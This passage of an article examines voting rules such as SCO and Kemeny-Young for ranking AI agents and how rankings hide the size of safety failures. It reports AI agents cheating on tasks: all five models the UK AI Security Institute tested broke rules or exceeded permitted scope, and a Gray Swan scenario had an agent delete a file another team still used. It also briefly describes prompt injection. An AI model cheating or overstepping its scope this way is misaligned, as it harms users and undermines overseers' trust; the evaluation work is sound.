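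When tasks varied more, the best method was one that looks for a set of tasks representing the whole range, with an error of 0.037. But its best setting kept all 50 tasks. The researchers suggest that the gain may have come from averaging each agent's scores within a task before turning them into a vote.

Ranked pairs had more than twice Elo's error in the clone test even though it is clone-consistent. This is possible because clone consistency concerns the winner once the votes are known, while the test measures how fast a method learns. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs, compared with 28 for eight agents, so the same number of samples gives much less information about each pair. The researchers cloned agents at random and used a coin toss to place each copy just above or just below the original. They did not test what happens when a developer enters slightly worse copies of a single agent to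 push it up the ranking.

On Atari, SCO did best and averaging did worst, even though the researchers had rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 100. They describe SCO's lead over Elo as twofold, but the errors they report for the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.7 for the top three and 1.35 for the whole ranking. Ranked pairs also beat Elo on the top three, but Elo beat ranked pairs on the whole ranking, by 0.011 to 0.013.

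The Atari test also favours SCO by design. Nobody knows the true ranking of these agents, so the researchers used the Kemeny ranking of the 57 games instead. SCO approximates that ranking, whereas a method that weighs the size of score differences may approximate a different one. The researchers defend using the Kemeny ranking with a check on 1,000 synthetic examples for each setting. The Kemeny ranking was exactly right in all the examples with similar tasks, and the true ranking had the best possible Kemeny score in 82.2% of those with varied tasks. But the examples came from the Mallows model, for which Kemeny-Young is the natural estimate. Atari may not fit that model, since 15 of the 57 games reverse at least 8 of the 28 pairs in the Kemeny ranking. The Atari result is good evidence that SCO approaches the Kemeny ranking quickly, but not that the Kemeny ranking is the right target.

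### Later uses

The largest published use of SCO so far is in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), a four-author paper that Lanctot co-wrote. The researchers had a language model write and improve search algorithms that can play many different games. They ran the process five times and compared each result with 15 existing algorithms on 50 training games, 19 held-out games, 360 games that a language model had turned from written rules into code, and 17 games with neural networks.

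Each game produced one vote, a ranking of the 16 algorithms by AlphaRank. This method simulates a population in which players keep switching to more successful strategies. The researchers then used SCO to combine the votes. With 50 milliseconds per move, the new algorithms had an average rating of 509.4 on the held-out games, against 506.6 for the best existing algorithm. On the synthesised games the figures were 509.0 and 506.9. All five runs came first on the synthesised games, and four of the five did so on the held-out games.

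These ratings are hard to interpret because every algorithm is between about 490 and 512 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Li and colleagues attribute the narrow band to SCO's logistic curve. They also report how often one algorithm outranks another, which is much more informative than a gap of a few rating points. The new algorithms ranked above PUCT, a standard search method, in 62.2% of the held-out games and 70.4% of the synthesised ones.

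The narrow band also suggests that the descent stopped early. On the synthesised games, the new algorithms outranked each rival in between 56.6% and 81.1% of games on average. An agent that beats every rival in most games has a rating of 1,000 at the minimum of the loss. The order may still be correct, but Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee it for ratings this far from the minimum. Li and colleagues chose SCO because 16 algorithms have too many orders to check one by one. But an exact method that builds the best ranking from smaller groups would consider only 65,536 groups, so they could have computed the Kemeny ranking itself.

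Image processing researchers have also drawn on SCO. Some image filters need to put colours in order, although colours have no natural order. *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology* (2025) starts from SCO but notes that it rates only a fixed set of items, so a new set means solving the problem again. The paper therefore uses a function that assigns a position to any colour. AI evaluators face the same limitation when they add a new model to a benchmark.

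Other researchers have used the Kemeny-Young rule without SCO. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) ranks models that extract information from medical reports, treating each metric or use case as a voter. When there are too many possible orders to check them all, it uses simulated annealing, a randomised search. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), language models rank one another's answers. Of the voting rules tested, Kemeny-Young agreed best and most consistently with human rankings. This supports the rule more independently than the Atari test does, because the standard was human judgement.

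Diaz himself has worked on an evaluation that used Elo. He is the third author of *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a 2024 contest for agents that negotiate and cooperate in text-based simulations. The organisers ranked the entries by Elo in scenarios the contestants had not seen. The top five then played one another to decide the winner.

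## What a ranking says about progress and dangerous capabilities

The tutorial that Diaz helped prepare starts from scientific progress, which the presenters call "critically important to identify and measure" in the abstract on the University of Bath page. They add that researchers usually measure progress indirectly, by testing models and algorithms on particular tasks. They do not explain how a ranking would measure it.

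The abstract does not mention safety testing. The presenters come closest when they say that the use of more complex systems creates a need for "well-grounded and transparent evaluations". Diaz has co-written a paper on AI safety, but it is about how societies live with disagreements they cannot resolve. Any lesson drawn from voting rules for tests of dangerous capabilities is therefore an inference from how the rules work, not a claim made by Diaz and his co-authors.

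### How fast the field moves

Suppose ten agents take the same fifty tests in two consecutive years, and all of them improve but none overtakes another on any test. Each test counts as a vote that ranks the agents, and these votes don't change, so each voting rule returns the same ranking both years. An evaluator can detect the improvement by ranking old and new versions together. If a new version beats its predecessor on 45 of the 50 tests, it has almost certainly improved, but the count doesn't show by how much. SCO ratings can't show how large the improvement is either, because they are only meant to put agents in order.

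A ranking with dates gives a little information about the pace of progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that GPT-4 led its Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. An evaluator could calculate the length of each lead from a dated ranking alone. But leaders may change quickly because the field is moving fast, or because several companies are so close that tiny improvements change their order. To tell which, an evaluator needs to know how far apart the models' scores are.

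Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind Epoch's index. They give each model m a capability C(m), and each benchmark b a difficulty D(b) and a slope α(b), and choose the numbers so that predicted scores come close to actual ones:

score(m, b) = σ(α(b) · (C(m) − D(b)))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve that SCO uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, much like a player facing an opponent with the same Elo rating. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so the method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

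The estimated capabilities are 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts scores of 33.4% and 87.5%. On one with the same slope and difficulty 0, it predicts 99.5% and almost 100%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 54 points on one benchmark and less than half a point on the other, so raw scores are a poor guide to the pace of progress.

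Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their data also suggest that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is weak evidence by itself, because their detection procedure falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average when they ran it on simulated data that had none. But a separate measure, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, also started growing faster in 2024.

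No ranking could produce these figures, which depend on two strong assumptions by Ho and colleagues. The first is that a single number describes a model's capability. They concede that this is false. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The second assumption is that the curve is S-shaped. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but widen some gaps between them and narrow others, and any claim about acceleration depends on those gaps. The choice of tasks matters here too, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight.

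Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler method that keeps the sizes of scores. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The weights fix a rate of exchange between tests. In the October version (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a coding test called FrontierCode 2.0 has a weight of 15% and HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult exam questions, has 10%, so a gain of two points on the first offsets a loss of three on the second. The average also counts a rise from 10 to 20 on a test the same as a rise from 80 to 90.

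Within one version, the index shows how far apart models are, which a ranking would not. Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 58, GPT-6 Astra had 57, and the best Google model had 50. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis had put an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, first with 63. The top score then fell because the company changed the tests. The change also widened the lead over the best open-weight model, one whose parameters the public can download, from 3 points to 12. Since October, Artificial Analysis has published a separate Progress Index to track capability over time.

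### Saturated tests produce ties

Test makers have to keep replacing tests as models improve. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, because it was saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too high to tell them apart. In a ranking method that treats tasks as voters, a saturated task counts as a voter with no preference among the top models.

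In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026), Fernando Diaz of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Diaz who co-wrote the SCO paper) measured how common such ties are. Across five families of benchmarks, two agents tied on about 75% of task instances when judged only on whether they succeeded, so only about 25 of every 100 instances would help decide which agent is better.

Fernando Diaz proposes comparing how the agents reached their results. In the most cautious version, an agent that succeeds beats one that fails. If both succeed, the faster one wins, and if both fail, the one that got further wins. Comparisons of this kind cut the share of ties to about 35%. He concludes that some apparent saturation comes from the measure rather than the tasks. He ranked the agents with the Bradley-Terry model and left other ways of combining the comparisons to future work.

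Breaking ties also lets very small differences decide the result. In an example from Fernando Diaz, agent A completes all five tasks, while agent B completes four of them one step faster than A and fails the fifth. B wins by four tasks to one, although A has the higher success rate and the lower average time on the tasks each agent completed. He considers the averages misleading and B the better agent. That is reasonable if the fifth task was a web search, but much less so if B failed it by deleting a customer's files.

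### Safer than its rivals, or safe enough

Voting rules suit a company that wants to know which of several agents is safest overall, because that means comparing the agents across several tests. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to determine whether it crosses a danger threshold. Voting rules cannot be used for this, because the answer should not depend on which other models are in the ranking.

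OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement separately, and compares them with levels called High and Critical. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it ranked below three rivals that could help more.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating in cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A ranking of the five would still put one of them first. The institute counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the permitted scope. Its automated monitor can miss cases, so it treats its rates as lower bounds, which can prove that a model has crossed a threshold but not that it has stayed below one.

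A majority of tests can give a bad answer even to the company's question. Suppose three agents take five safety tests, each scored by the percentage of runs without a serious error.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 40 | 87.2 |
| Q | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 97.8 |
| R | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 96 | 96.8 |

P beats Q and R by four tests to one, so P is the Condorcet winner. SCO, the Borda count and Elo would all rank it first. Approval voting, with each test approving its top two, would choose Q, which is never last. The votes show that P came third on the fifth test but not what it scored, so they would be the same if P had scored 95.

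Q has the higher mean here, but averages can hide the same failure. P's mean of 87.2 is also the mean of an agent that scores 87.2 on every test. P could also rank first on a long enough benchmark. It scores 57 points below Q on the fifth test, so 58 one-point wins would outweigh that failure, while under majority voting two would be enough. Averaging is safer than majority voting in this case, though many benchmarks have far more than 58 items.

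### From cheating rates to ranks

Published safety results show how much information a ranking can discard. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a file that another team was still using.

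The cheating rates for 20 models run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ranking the models removes the size of the gaps between them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in twentieth place, cheated almost 12 percentage points more often than Grok 4.7, which is nineteenth at 50.9%. At the top, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are only 0.3 points apart. If every model cheated a tenth as often, the ranking would stay the same, even though the agents would be much safer to use.

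Ranks can also make a result look more certain than it is. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval covers nearly the whole range between GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%, so Opus 5.5's true rank could be several places higher or lower.

The published rate is itself an average, so it can hide how cheating varies across scenarios. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4%, the same as an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. If each scenario counted as one vote for the agent that cheats less in it, the first agent would win by 24 to 1. A user whose work resembles the one bad scenario couldn't tell from either the average or the vote that the first agent always cheats there.

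Voting theory is more useful when safety tests rank models in different orders. According to Faisal, Google's newest models trail OpenAI's and Anthropic's on cheating but are among the strongest against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The two rates measure different harms, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. Someone who wants a single safety ranking has to combine the orders, and a voting rule at least makes the method explicit.

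### Repairs within the voting approach

The VasE paper already lets evaluators give tasks different weights. In the five-test example, Q beats P only if the fifth test gets more than four votes. With five votes, that test outvotes the other four combined, so Q would win even if it had scored 97 on it and P 96. The weight doesn't depend on how badly an agent fails the test. It also needs revising whenever someone adds tests, because four more narrow wins for P would put P back in front.

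A minimum standard deals with the disaster more directly. If every agent must score at least 90 on every test, P drops out, and Q beats R on all five. The evaluator should apply the standard before counting the votes, because under Borda or Elo a disqualified agent could still affect the order of the others. On Gray Swan's cheating test, a ceiling of 5% would admit at least six of the 20 models, and a ceiling of zero would admit none.

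This seems the best available repair, but it brings back the sizes of scores, which voting rules leave out. Somebody has to decide that 90 is acceptable and 89 is not, and voting theory provides no way to choose that cutoff. Measurement error also matters again. Claude Opus 5.5 would pass a 5% ceiling at 4.1%, although its confidence interval extends well above 5%.

A different approach is to choose the tests more carefully. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025) study how to pick a small set of metrics that represents a larger one, using only the rankings that the metrics produce. One of their conditions, for a given group size g, is that if at least ℓ · g of the original metrics place an agent in the top r, at least ℓ of the chosen metrics must do the same, for every r. With 100 metrics and g = 10, an agent that comes first on 23 metrics must come first on at least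 two of the chosen metrics. Lanctot and colleagues adapted *Metritocracy* in their active-evaluation study for the method that looks for representative tasks.

Proportional representation protects results that many metrics share, but a rare disaster shows up on few of them. In the five-test example with g = 2, tests 1 and 2 are a valid selection. P ranks first on both, and the selection omits the test it failed. Procaccia and colleagues also let an evaluator name groups of metrics that the selection must represent, which could keep a group of safety tests from being left out. However, the evaluator has to know beforehand which tests belong in the group, and each selected test still contributes only a ranking.

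### Reporting the details instead

In an April 2023 *Science* article, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues proposed a more basic change. They argued that aggregate scores hide where a system fails, and asked researchers to break results down by the features of the problems and publish the outcome for each test item. A reader of such a report would see P's 40 on the fifth test.

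The tutorial by Lanctot, Larson and Gemp cites the article among earlier critiques of evaluation, but practice has only partly changed. More than two years later, Ho and colleagues worked with average scores, partly because results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. Gray Swan, however, publishes its results for each model and environment.

Readers of a detailed report have to combine the results themselves. Testing 20 models in 25 scenarios produces 500 cheating rates, and a buyer who has to pick one model will weigh them by some rule, probably an unstated one. An evaluator can publish both the details and a ranking, and the ranking is easier to check when the votes behind it are public.

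Secrecy is a harder obstacle. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and 60% of the current Intelligence Index comes from private tests or tests with hidden answers. An evaluator can still number the items and publish a pass or fail for each one without revealing its content. Outsiders could then recompute a ranking or find a cluster of failures, but they could not judge whether the failures were trivial or dangerous.
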